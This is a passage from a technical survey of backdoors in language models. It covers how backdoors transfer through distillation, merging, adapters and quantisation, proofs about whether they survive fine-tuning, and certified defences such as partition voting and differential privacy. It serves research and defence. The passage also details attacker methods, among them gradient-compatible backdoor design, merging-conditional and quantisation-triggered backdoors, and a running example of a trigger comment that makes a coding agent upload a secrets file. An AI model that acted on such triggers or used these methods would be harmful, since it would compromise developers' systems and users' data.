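With the trigger at the end, Llama and Gemma students learned nearly the same backdoor with or without a teacher. Two other results make it more likely that the distilled students learned the backdoor from the poisoned data than from their teachers. The Llama teachers' selectivity ranged from 0.09 to 0.61, yet all their students ended up near 0.91. The Gemma teachers refused 44% to 89% of instructions with "tq" in the middle, but their students refused only 10% to 14%, much like the students without a teacher. A developer who replaced the teacher with a clean model but kept the same 150 poisoned prompt–answer pairs could still end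 up with a backdoor.

The teacher clearly mattered for the Gemma students with randomly placed triggers, whose selectivity was 0.54, compared with 0.10 without a teacher. Having a teacher also made the rule easier to learn for the Qwen students with the trigger at the end, but it is unclear how. Those students cannot have inherited a precise rule from their teachers, which refused after almost any two-letter ending.

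Qwen students trained only on the teachers' text reached a selectivity of 0.40, most of the way to 0.51. They saw the same refusals on triggered prompts as the students without a teacher, so the difference must have come from the 2,850 ordinary answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a small model learns answers written by a related model more easily than human ones, which leaves more capacity for the poisoned examples, but they did not test this.

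Qwen students refused 7% of instructions ending in "tq" after training with 60 triggered prompts, and 95% after training with 150. With no triggered prompts, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family. This result appears to conflict with Mansurov et al.'s experiments, in which rare triggers passed through logits, but differences in scoring may explain much of the gap. Sumit et al. counted only the exact refusal, and by that standard Mansurov et al.'s students also scored zero.

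### Subliminal learning

A teacher can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, which researchers call subliminal learning. In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), a teacher that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference passed on only when both models came from the same base model.

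Dubiński et al. showed that a backdoor can partly transfer through training on number sequences. Their teacher model answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on number sequences with the teacher's logits, a student from the same base model answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and 0.0% of prompts with men's names. They also report transfer through text alone, but it took 4.5 million number sequences. The 3,000 sequences in Mansurov et al.'s experiments may have been too few.

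The shared-base condition now looks less strict than it first did. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that subliminal learning does not require the teacher and student to have the same starting weights, size or architecture. The effect may still be much weaker between unrelated models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, compared with a few per cent for a Llama student. Both studies concern simple traits, so they do not settle whether a backdoor would transfer between model families.

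### Merged models

Merging uses the attacker's weights directly but dilutes them. In a common method called task arithmetic, the developer subtracts a shared base model from each fine-tuned model, multiplies the differences by a number λ, and adds them to the base:

merged weights = base + λ(Δ₁ + Δ₂)

If Δ₁ contains a backdoor, a small λ shrinks it along with everything else the model learned, and Δ₂ may interfere with it. In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), merging reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor in an 8-billion-weight Llama model from 100% to 0%. A backdoor designed for merging remained effective in tests on three models with four merging methods. As with fine-tuning, the removal of an ordinary backdoor doesn't show that one designed to survive would also be removed.

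An attacker can make a backdoor that appears only after merging. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on which the attack had a 0% success rate, both with and without the trigger. When the researchers merged it with a coding model, the success rate with the trigger rose to between 91.7% and 95.8%, for values of λ from 0.4 to 1.4, while the rate without the trigger stayed below 2%. Testing the supplied model before the merge would not have revealed the backdoor, even to a developer who knew the trigger.

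These λ results come from one pair of models, and the scoring relied on keyword matching, which can count a useless answer as a successful attack. It is also unclear how well such a backdoor would work if the developer merged several models or trained the merged model further.

### Adapters and quantised copies

A backdoor in a LoRA adapter will work for any user who attaches the adapter to the base weights the attacker used, because the combined weights W + AB are then identical to the attacker's. The backdoor is less certain to work if the user attaches the adapter to a modified base or combines it with other adapters, and there is little evidence on either case.

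Many users also quantise the base model, storing each weight with fewer bits, typically 4 or 8 instead of 16. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack in which the adapter's hidden behaviour appears only when the user has quantised the base. The attacker supplies only the adapter and does not know which quantisation settings the user will choose. Testing an adapter on the full-precision base may therefore not be enough, but this attack is not evidence of how well ordinary backdoors in adapters survive reuse.

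Quantisation can also affect backdoors in complete models. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents planted backdoors by editing the weights of models that process both images and text. The backdoor in one content-moderation model kept its 100% success rate at both 4 and 8 bits. Another model's backdoor worked 96% of the time at 4 bits but stopped working at 8 bits, so coarser rounding does not always do more damage. Several other edited models stopped handling clean inputs properly after quantisation, although their unedited versions still worked. These results may not carry over to models that process only text.

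Quantisation can itself activate harmful behaviour. It rounds many different weights to the same value. For example, if the permitted values are multiples of 0.1, both 0.26 and 0.34 become 0.3. *AGENTQ* (2026) explains that an attacker can exploit this by finding full-precision weights that behave well but round to a malicious model. *Mind the Gap* (2025) treats such attacks as backdoors with quantisation as the trigger. This use of "backdoor" is broader than usual, because the harmful behaviour depends on how the user stores the model and needs no special input.

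In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), translation models that had passed checks at full precision swapped "friend" and "foe" in up to 85% of cases after quantisation. The attack's success depended on the quantisation method, the type of model and the number of bits. To know how a quantised model behaves, a developer therefore has to test the copy that users will run.

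## Can survival through further training be bounded by proof?

Each experiment so far tested a few training runs, whereas a proof could cover every run of a given kind. A developer would want a proof that the attack success rate must fall below some level after further training, while an attacker would want a proof that it must stay above some level. Most known results help the attacker, and the main one that helps the developer relies on assumptions that language models do not meet.

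### The effect of one training step

Let θ be the model's weights and L_bd the backdoor loss, which is the average of −log π(a\* | x ⊕ δ) over triggered inputs. This loss is low when the model gives the target behaviour a high probability. The developer never sees L_bd and trains only to lower the clean loss L_cl, the model's average error on clean examples.

The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Write g_cl and g_bd for the gradients of the two losses. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the developer moves the weights from θ to θ − η g_cl. This changes the backdoor loss by about

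−η (g_cl · g_bd)

where the dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If it is positive, the clean step also strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the clean step weakens it.

To limit the error in this estimate, suppose that L_bd is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance the weights move. Write d = −η g_cl for the step and ‖d‖ for its length. After a fraction s of the step, the gradient differs from g_bd by at most βs‖d‖. Adding this up over the whole step gives

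|L_bd(θ + d) − L_bd(θ) − g_bd · d| ≤ ∫₀¹ βs‖d‖² ds = (βη²/2) ‖g_cl‖²

For example, a model with two weights could have g_cl = (3, 1) and g_bd = (−1, 2), with η = 0.1. The dot product is −3 + 2 = −1, so the backdoor loss rises by an estimated 0.1. The error is at most 0.05β. If β = 1, the loss rises by between 0.05 and 0.15. If β = 4, the error could be as large as 0.2, which is too large to tell whether the loss rises or falls.

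Developers usually train large models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each entry of the gradient. Early in training, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount. If both weights in the example move down by 0.1, the estimated change is −0.1 × (−1 + 2) = −0.1, so the same clean data now strengthen the backdoor.

### How attackers use the estimate

An attacker knows the trigger, so they can compute g_bd, and they can estimate g_cl from clean data similar to the developer's. Zhan and colleagues designed their prepared backdoor this way. They measured two properties of a model before release:

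- strength: S = −log(L_bd + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite
- compatibility: C = (g_bd · g_cl) / ‖g_bd‖

Compatibility is the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient. Its sign predicts whether the first clean training step will strengthen or weaken the backdoor.

| Property and backdoor | 3B model | 7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength, ordinary | 9.5 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
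| Strength, prepared | 11.5 | 14.3 | 16.1 |
| Compatibility, ordinary | −0.121 | −0.079 | −0.135 |
| Compatibility, prepared | +0.001 | +0.016 | +0.024 |

The ordinary backdoors all had negative compatibility, which fits the sharp drop in their success during fine-tuning. Preparation made compatibility positive in all three models.

Raising C directly would be expensive, because the attacker would have to differentiate a quantity that already contains gradients. Zhan and colleagues instead measured the clean loss at slightly shifted weights. If ĝ is g_bd scaled to length 1 and h is a small number, the one-step estimate gives

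L_cl(θ − hĝ) ≈ L_cl(θ) − hC

A low clean loss at the shifted weights therefore tends to go with high compatibility. The attacker trains an adapter to lower this shifted loss, the backdoor loss and the ordinary clean loss together, then merges the adapter into the model. The attacker computes ĝ only once, before training the adapter, so ĝ becomes less accurate as the weights change.

Zhan and colleagues also created variants of one model with similar strength but different compatibility. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was generally higher in the more compatible variants, though the trend was uneven. They measured compatibility on the developer's own training data, which a real attacker would not have.

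The two properties poorly predict how much of a backdoor will remain in different models. The prepared 30B model scored higher than the prepared 7B model on both, but after fine-tuning its backdoor worked in only 37% of triggered sessions, compared with 74% for the 7B model. Even in the 7B model, where positive compatibility predicted that the first clean step would strengthen the backdoor, the backdoor failed in about a quarter of triggered sessions after 3,000 steps. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that gradients change during training and that their approximation does not predict the whole run.

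Cui and colleagues' P-Trojan attack applies the same idea to the choice of trigger. It searches for tokens that maximise the cosine similarity of the two gradients, (g_bd · g_cl) / (‖g_bd‖ ‖g_cl‖). To save computation, its main formula uses gradients with respect to the final layer's token representations instead of the weights.

In one comparison, the gradient similarity was 0.20 for a trigger made of rare words and 0.60 for P-Trojan. Training on clean film reviews cut the rare-word trigger's success rate from 100% to 70% and left P-Trojan's at 100%. Cui and colleagues attribute the drop to conflict between the gradients, but a similarity of 0.20 is positive, so the one-step estimate would predict that this training strengthens the backdoor. The discrepancy may arise because gradients can align for the token representations but conflict for the weights that training changes.

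### Bounds on the backdoor loss

Cui and colleagues also state a bound for continued training. If the weights move by a total distance of at most Δ and the clean loss does not rise, then

new L_bd ≤ old L_bd + (β/2)Δ² − vΔG cos φ

Here cos φ is the cosine similarity, G is an upper limit on gradient length, and v is a positive constant whose value the paper does not give. The result assumes linear or softmax activation functions, but the Qwen and Llama models in the experiments also use others. It also assumes a limit only on how fast the loss changes, although the Δ² term would normally require a limit on how fast the gradient changes (smoothness).

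The condition on the clean loss is also too weak to support the bound. Suppose the clean and backdoor gradients are g_cl = (1, 0) and g_bd = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the weights move by (−0.01, 0.1), then to first order the clean loss falls by 0.01 and the backdoor loss rises by 0.074. Training can therefore improve clean performance and still weaken a backdoor whose gradient is well aligned with the clean gradient. The bound requires the weights to move roughly along the clean gradient, which is a reasonable assumption for one step of gradient descent but much less so for a long run.

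*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studies models that match images with captions. A small trigger pattern, like a QR code, makes the model treat an image as, for example, a banana. For one clean training step, the paper uses the same inequality as above, with a limit on the curvature of the loss in place of β. It adds a condition under which the two gradients cannot oppose each other.

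The attacker chooses the trigger so that images containing it have internal representations close to those of ordinary banana images. Let r be the distance between the centres of these two groups, and m the distance between the centre of the banana images and the centre of images from other classes. According to the theorem, g_cl · g_bd ≥ 0 if m > kr, where k measures how unevenly weight changes affect the representations. If r = 0.05 and k = 10, m would have to exceed 0.5.

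Liang and colleagues conclude that, with a small enough learning rate, a training step on clean data will not raise the backdoor loss. This does not quite follow, because the theorem allows the dot product to be exactly zero, in which case the bound permits a small rise at any learning rate. The theorem's conditions must also hold after every step. The theorem bounds the loss, although the abstract describes it as a bound on attack success.

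In the experiments, the backdoor still worked on 99.99% of triggered images after ordinary fine-tuning and on 96.32% after the most effective of four fine-tuning defences. The proof relies on the loss used to train models to match images with captions, so it does not directly apply to models that predict the next token.

### Why these bounds do not protect a developer

Both results put an upper bound on the backdoor loss, which helps an attacker because a low average loss guarantees a high success rate. The average probability of the target behaviour is at least e^(−average loss), so an average loss of 0.1 means an average probability of at least 90%.

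A developer would need the opposite guarantee, that a high average loss means a low success rate, but this does not hold. Suppose the loss is 0 on half of all triggered inputs and 20 on the rest. The average is 10, but the attack succeeds about 50% of the time. If the loss were 10 on every input, the average would be the same, but the probability of success would be e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

Long target behaviours make the average even less informative. The backdoor loss for the upload command is the sum of the losses on its tokens. If the command has 40 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.78, the total loss is about 10. But if the model always chooses the most likely token, as in Zhan and colleagues' tests, it would still write the full command every time.

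A useful guarantee for the developer would therefore have to limit success on almost every triggered input, even when the developer does not know the trigger. Without the trigger and the target behaviour, the developer cannot compute g_bd or even apply the one-step estimate to their own model.

### How the error grows over a training run

The smoothness inequality works in both directions, so it also gives a lower limit on the backdoor loss after each step. In principle, a developer who knows the trigger could add up these limits over a whole run and show that the loss must have risen.

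For a model with 7 billion weights, the error makes this hopeless. If each weight moves by 10⁻⁵ in one step, the length of the step is 10⁻⁵ × √(7 × 10⁹), or about 0.84. For illustration, let β = 10. The possible error is then:

- in one step: (10/2) × 0.84² ≈ 3.5
- over 3,000 steps: 3,000 × 3.5 = 10,500

A loss of 10 can mean that the target behaviour almost never occurs, so the developer can learn nothing from an estimate with an error of up to 10,500. To keep the total error below 1, β would have to be less than about 0.001. If each weight moved by 5 × 10⁻⁵, the full learning rate in Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuning, the error would be 25 times larger.

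The bound by Cui and colleagues uses the distance between the starting and final weights, so its error depends on the directions of the training steps. The Δ² term would be about 31 million if all 3,000 steps pointed in the same direction, but again about 10,500 if they were at right angles to one another.

These figures are worst cases, so the true error may be much smaller. An attacker can still use the estimate to help design a backdoor that survives further training in an experiment.

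### A proof that fine-tuning removes backdoors

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) proves a result that favours the developer. The attacker poisons a share α of the training data, and training finds the weights θ_mix that minimise αL_p + (1 − α)L₀, where L_p is the loss on poisoned examples and L₀ is the loss on clean ones. Let θ₀ be the weights that minimise L₀ alone.

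They assume that both losses are strongly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Write σ_p and σ_b for the minimum curvature of L_p and L₀. The distance between the poisoned model and the clean one then satisfies

‖θ_mix − θ₀‖ ≤ α‖∇L_p(θ₀)‖ / (ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b)

where ∇L_p(θ₀) is the gradient of the poisoned loss at the clean model. The proof is short. At θ_mix, the gradient of the combined loss is zero. At θ₀, the clean part of that gradient is zero, which leaves α∇L_p(θ₀). In a bowl with minimum curvature σ, the gradient at any point is at least σ times the distance to the bottom. The combined loss has minimum curvature ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b, and dividing by it gives the bound.

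Their main theorem says that fine-tuning on clean data brings the weights within a distance ε of θ₀ after

αγ_p / (ε(ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b)) steps

where γ_p is the smoothness constant of the poisoned loss, and the learning rate at step t is 1/(σ_b t). If α = 0.1, both curvatures are 1, γ_p = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 100 steps.

The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, which removes the main difficulty. Such a loss has only one minimum, so two models that both do as well as possible on clean data must have identical weights, and one cannot contain a backdoor that the other lacks. A language model, however, can have many different settings of its weights with almost the same clean loss, including some with a backdoor, and clean training may not move it from one to another. The theorem also requires fine-tuning data from the same distribution as the original clean data, which a developer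 who adapts a supplied model to a new task will usually not have.

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues tested three attacks on image classifiers, which they updated 15 times with clean images gradually rotated or recoloured. The backdoors weakened over time, as the theorem predicts. The theorem also predicts that backdoors take longer to remove when a larger share of the training data is poisoned, but in the experiments this held only up to a point, beyond which they disappeared faster.

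The most effective countermeasure was to raise the learning rate to a peak of 0.5 during each update and then lower it again. Most backdoors did not survive a single update of this kind, and accuracy after 15 updates was still 99% on handwritten digits and 91% on photographs of objects. The researchers counted a backdoor as surviving only while its attack success rate was above 50%, so one that still worked on 40% of triggered images would have counted as gone. The attacks were also standard ones that were not designed to survive later training.

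### A backdoor that gradient descent cannot change

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client who receives a classifier from an untrusted supplier and runs some gradient descent on it to try to disrupt any backdoor. The paper shows that a backdoor that recognises its trigger by checking a digital signature can survive this training. The argument does not depend on the signature and works for any network whose output is strictly 0 or 1.

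Let N be such a network, with the backdoor already in it. The attacker makes three copies, N₁, N₂ and N₃, which start with the same weights but store them separately. A final gate outputs the majority vote, which is 1 if N₁ + N₂ + N₃ > 1.5 and 0 otherwise. Because the copies agree, the new network gives the same answer as N on every input, with or without the trigger.

Now change one weight slightly and keep all the others fixed:

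- If the weight is inside one of the copies, the change can affect only that copy's vote. The other two copies still agree, so the majority stays the same.
- If the weight is in the final gate, the three votes still add up to about 0 or 3. A small change cannot push the sum across the threshold of 1.5.

In both cases the output stays exactly the same. The loss depends on the weights only through the output, so every entry of its gradient is zero, whatever the training example. The update is therefore θ − η × 0 = θ. Since the weights have not changed, the same reasoning applies to every later step. Training therefore leaves the attack success rate unchanged.

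This result needs no assumption about the learning rate, the number of steps or the developer's data. It is this general mainly because the output is strictly 0 or 1, which gives gradient descent no information about how to improve. A single copy would have a zero gradient on most inputs. The three copies handle the remaining case, in which an input falls exactly on a threshold and the gradient of a single copy may not exist.

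### Does the proof apply to language models?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and developers train it with a loss that depends on these probabilities. If the majority vote gave one token a probability of 1, the loss would be infinite whenever the correct token was a different one, and the developer would notice immediately.

The attacker could replace the final gate with a smooth one, such as p = 1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 1.5))), where s is the sum of the votes. Suppose all three copies vote 1. If 1 is the correct answer, the slope of the usual loss, −log p, is only about 3 × 10⁻⁶. If the correct answer is 0, the loss is −log(1 − p) and its slope is about 10. Gradient descent can then change the final gate, so the proof no longer holds.

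Some training methods, such as weight decay, also change weights whose gradient is zero. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, including the weights in all three copies. Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoor with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a decay setting of 0.01. With those values, weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷ at each step taken at the full learning rate.

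Whether this disables the backdoor depends on how the attacker built it. Suppose the developer does not apply decay to the thresholds, which is common. A single gate that fires only when all 1,000 of its inputs are 1, with a threshold of 999.5, would stop working after about 1,000 steps. The attacker could do the same job with a tree of two-input gates, each with a threshold of 1.5, which would keep working for about 575,000 steps.

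Some adapters also fall outside the proof. A separate adapter on each copy can change only that copy's vote, so its gradient is still zero. A single adapter that spans all three copies could change two votes at once, which the proof does not cover, although the 0-or-1 outputs would usually still block its gradient. A new component that reads the input and adds its own score after the vote can learn normally. Clean training would teach it to correct mistakes on clean inputs, so the backdoor might still work, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

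The most obvious drawback for the attacker is that the network cannot learn anything else. A developer who trained it for 3,000 steps would see exactly the same loss on the same examples at the end as at the start, and would probably investigate.

The attacker could avoid this by protecting only the part of the network that contains the backdoor. Let N(x) now be an ordinary trainable model's score for the target behaviour, let V(x) be a detector that gives 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let the combined score be

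N(x) + cV(x)

On clean inputs V(x) = 0, so the gradient for c is zero, and V's strict 0-or-1 output blocks gradients to the weights inside it. Gradient descent on clean data can therefore improve N without changing the detector. The backdoor still works as long as c is larger than any lead another behaviour's score can gain over N(x). Training could in principle increase that lead, so the guarantee for this version is no longer unconditional. This version also adds an unusual component that someone with the weights might find. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far backdoors that are undetectable even with access to the weights can also persist through gradient descent.

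### Backdoors in the architecture

An attacker can also put the detector in the code that defines the network's layers. This is called an architectural backdoor, and researchers have studied it mainly in vision models. For example, a fixed calculation could compare the brightness of neighbouring pixels to detect a small chequered pattern in the corner of an image, then add a large number to the score for one class.

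The calculation has no trainable weights, so fine-tuning cannot change it. Even if a developer discarded all the supplied weights and retrained the network from random ones, the detector would remain. The three-copy network's backdoor, by contrast, is in its weights and would disappear if the developer replaced them.

Retraining could still weaken an architectural backdoor if its trigger pattern sometimes appeared in clean images, because the rest of the network could learn to compensate. Otherwise, clean training would not train it to do so.

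An architectural backdoor is easier to avoid when the supplier provides only weights. Developers often load a language model's weights into standard, publicly available code, which would not include the attacker's detector. The attacker would have to persuade the developer to run custom code, and the developer could read that code first.

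## What do certified defences guarantee, and for whom?

A developer who cannot prove that ordinary training removes backdoors can use a certified defence, which changes how the model is trained or run so that a proof is possible. The proof, called a certificate, covers attackers within some limit, such as a maximum number of poisoned examples or changed words. Some certified defences help only a developer who controls the training, while others also help someone who has received a finished model.

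### Training many models and counting votes

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data among many separate models. The method has three steps:

1. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each training example to one part of the data. The assignment depends only on the example's own content, so adding a poisoned example cannot move any of the others.
2. The developer trains one model on each part.
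3. Every model votes on each input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing one example changes one part of the data, so it can change at most one vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result therefore cannot change as long as

number of examples added or removed ≤ (n₁ − n₂) / 2

with a small correction for ties. Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30. The gap is 40, so about 20 poisoned examples cannot change the result. After 19, the worst possible vote is 51 to 49. After 20 it is 50 to 50, and the outcome depends on the rule for breaking ties. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part. The limit is then about 10 altered examples.

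The proof assumes that the attacker fully controls every model whose training data they touch, so it covers any poisoned content and any type of model. But it requires training to be exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. A part the attacker has not touched then always produces the same model.

Each certificate applies to one input. Suppose a coding agent's session contains the `# |TEST MODE|` comment, and the models vote 70 to 30 for running the script as the next command. If the attacker added no more than about 20 examples, models trained without them would also have chosen to run it. The developer does not need to know the trigger, because the models vote on every input.

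However, a wide gap alone is not reassuring. If the attacker poisoned 90 of the 100 parts, the models might vote 90 to 10 for the upload command. The formula would certify that result against 40 changes. This certificate would be correct but useless, because the attacker has already changed 90 parts.

The certificate also guarantees only the behaviour that models trained on clean data would have shown. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore adds the condition that the trigger must fail when the training data contain no poison. This excludes comments that ask for the upload directly, because clean models might also follow them.

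In Levine and Feizi's experiments, at least half of the test images had certificates against more than 500 added or removed examples for handwritten digits, 20 for traffic signs and nine for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Using more models raises the largest possible certificate but leaves each model less training data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a later method that reuses each example in several models to get larger certificates.

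Certified defences may have little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n examples to answer correctly, no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partitioning and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as it uses the most data-efficient learner.

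TextGuard, a 2023 method by Pei and colleagues for text classification, divides the words instead of the examples. It assigns every word to one of several groups, and each model sees only the words in its own group. A two-word trigger can therefore appear in the data of at most two models, however many examples the attacker poisons. If 20 models vote 16 to 4, the 12-vote gap covers a trigger of up to five words. In this basic form, the guarantee covers only the trigger words, because the wrong labels on poisoned examples still reach every model. Splitting up sentences also makes them harder to classify.

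### What 250 poisoned documents would require

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. These documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger.

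With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training tokens. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-weight Llama model to answer harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

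A defence can reasonably aim to withstand 250 added documents, although a backdoor with a more complex target behaviour than gibberish, such as uploading a particular file, might need more. Certifying a result against 250 requires a vote gap of at least 501. This takes 501 models if they all agree, and 1,253 if they split 70 to 30.

Training 501 language models from scratch would leave each one with very little data. If a developer divided the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-weight model among them, each would get about 519 million. Souly and colleagues used about 20 tokens per weight, and at that ratio 519 million tokens would suit a model with only 26 million weights. Total training compute might not rise, because each document goes to only one model, but the answers would come from much weaker models, and every question would have to go through all 501.

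The certificate may greatly understate how hard such a system would be to attack. It assumes that a single poisoned document gives the attacker control of a model, whereas Souly and colleagues found that 100 were not enough. If that also holds for the small models, an attacker would need more than 100 documents in each of 251 parts, or over 25,000 in total. This figure is unproven, and the experiments did not include models that small.

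### Certificates for generated text

A classifier picks one answer from a short list, but a language model chooses many tokens one after another. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extend voting to this case in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They certify either that an attacker cannot change the output at all or that an attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output.

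The second guarantee can be much stronger. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, splitting 40, 35 and 25 among three harmless options, with no votes for a harmful one. An attacker could change the result by moving three votes from the leader to the runner-up, but would have to move 26 votes to make a harmful token win outright. This guarantee requires the developer to specify the harmful outputs in advance.

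For longer outputs, the models vote on one token at a time, and all continue from the text chosen so far. The certificate for the whole response is the smallest certificate for any of its tokens. Voting on each token slows generation, because every model must finish a token before any can start the next.

The models could instead write whole phrases and vote on those, but the votes tend to split when the phrases are long. If each model independently picks the most common token 95% of the time, only about 13% of them (0.95⁴⁰) will write the same 40-token command.

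Ghitu and Wicker's largest experiment tested an agent that chose among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and used each part to fine-tune a LoRA adapter for the same 1-billion-weight model. The median certificate covered 249 changed examples, about the most that 500 models can provide. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

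Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, up from 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running the models in parallel could remove the delay but would need far more hardware. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but lowered the median certificate to 163 and accuracy to 54%.

Choosing a tool from a list is close to classification, but the certificates were much weaker when 20 models wrote open-ended replies. For one of the three models tested, also with 1 billion weights, the certificate covered on average the first 6.1 tokens of the reply if one example was changed, and the first 0.5 tokens if nine were. A better method of counting votes raised these averages only to 8.1 and 0.8.

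The same study tested an actual backdoor, which made models mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, when a prompt ended with "What do you think?". For one model and the subject Tesla, voting cut the attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. The certificates do not explain this drop, because the attacker poisoned about 10% of the data, far more than the nine examples that 20 models can tolerate. Each of the 20 models also trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, which may also have contributed. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the open problems.

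### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to hide whether a dataset contains any one person's record. It also limits how much any one poisoned example can affect training. The usual method caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to their sum.

A training method is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one example and any set S of possible trained models,

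P[train(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[train(D′) ∈ S]

Let S be the models that upload the `.env` file when the trigger comment appears in a particular session. Start with a clean dataset and add poisoned examples one at a time. If pⱼ is the probability of getting a model in S after j additions, then

p_k ≤ e^ε p_(k−1) ≤ e^(2ε) p_(k−2) ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) p₀

Privacy researchers call this group privacy. With k = 250 and ε = 0.01, the factor is e^2.5, or about 12. If clean training would produce a model in S one time in a million, poisoned training would do so at most about 12 times in a million. With ε = 1, the factor is e^250, or about 4 × 10^108, so the bound is useless.

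The noise needed for ε = 0.01 would probably prevent a language model from learning much, and developers commonly accept values between 1 and 10. These values still limit the effect of a single example, but the group bound gives no protection against 250 examples.

Most practical methods also provide a weaker guarantee, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the definition. Over k examples, the additions amount to

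δ(e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

For k = 250, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is about 0.001, which raises the limit in the example above from 12 in a million to about 1,100 in a million.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as an example. If the developer splits each document into two training sequences and applies the privacy guarantee to sequences, 250 documents count as 500 examples. At ε = 0.01, the factor rises from 12 to e⁵, or about 148.

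Differential privacy needs only one model, and its guarantee does not depend on a vote for each input. But the guarantee applies to the training method, not to the particular model it produces. A developer could not tell from ε whether their model was in S.

### Models that share a starting point

In Ghitu and Wicker's tool-choosing experiment, all 500 adapters shared the same supplied weights. If those weights had contained a backdoor that survived fine-tuning, all 500 models might have chosen the attacker's tool. With a vote of 500 to 0, the malicious choice would have received the largest possible certificate. The proof limits only what an attacker can do through the fine-tuning data, so it does not cover a backdoor already in the supplied weights.

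Differential privacy has the same gap. The supplied weights are the same whether or not the fine-tuning data contain poison, so p₀ already includes the effect of any backdoor in those weights. If clean fine-tuning would leave a working backdoor 90% of the time, the bound is 12 × 0.9 = 10.8, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, tested TextGuard in this situation by training 20 voting models from a version of BERT that already contained Kurita and colleagues' backdoor. The attack still succeeded on 52.6% of triggered film reviews. TextGuard's proof covers poison in the data that its models train on, so this result does not contradict it, but a developer who relied on the proof here would have been misled.

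A developer could avoid the problem by starting from several unrelated base models. If five suppliers' models agreed unanimously, any two suppliers could be malicious without changing the result. This holds only if the other three models are free of the backdoor, which the developer cannot assume if some suppliers trained on the same data or distilled each other's models.

### Smoothing numeric inputs

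The recipient of a finished model can also defend it without retraining by using randomised smoothing, which means adding random noise to each input many times and averaging the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version of this defence that applies to models that take a list of d numbers and return a value between −1 and 1.

Let h be the supplied model and h̃ its smoothed version, which averages h over noise with standard deviation σ in each entry. For any two inputs x and x′,

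|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) ‖x − x′‖

This holds for any h, including one that an attacker designed. If the noise is much larger than the trigger, the noisy copies of x and x′ fall in nearly the same region, so the average output of h must be close for both.

The noise can also make the model less accurate. If L limits how quickly the correct answer changes as the input changes, and clean inputs are spread evenly over some region, the theorem says that

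average error of h̃ ≤ average error of h + 2Lσ√d

The theorem's two bounds are difficult to make useful together. Suppose each entry is a pixel's brightness from 0 to 1, and the correct answer is −1 for some images and 1 for others. Two images can be at most √d apart, so L must be at least 2/√d, and the added error term is at least 4σ. Because the error can never exceed 2, the accuracy bound is informative only if σ is below 0.5. With σ that small, the first bound keeps the change in output below 1 only for triggers of length up to 0.13, while changing a single pixel from black to white takes a trigger of length 1.

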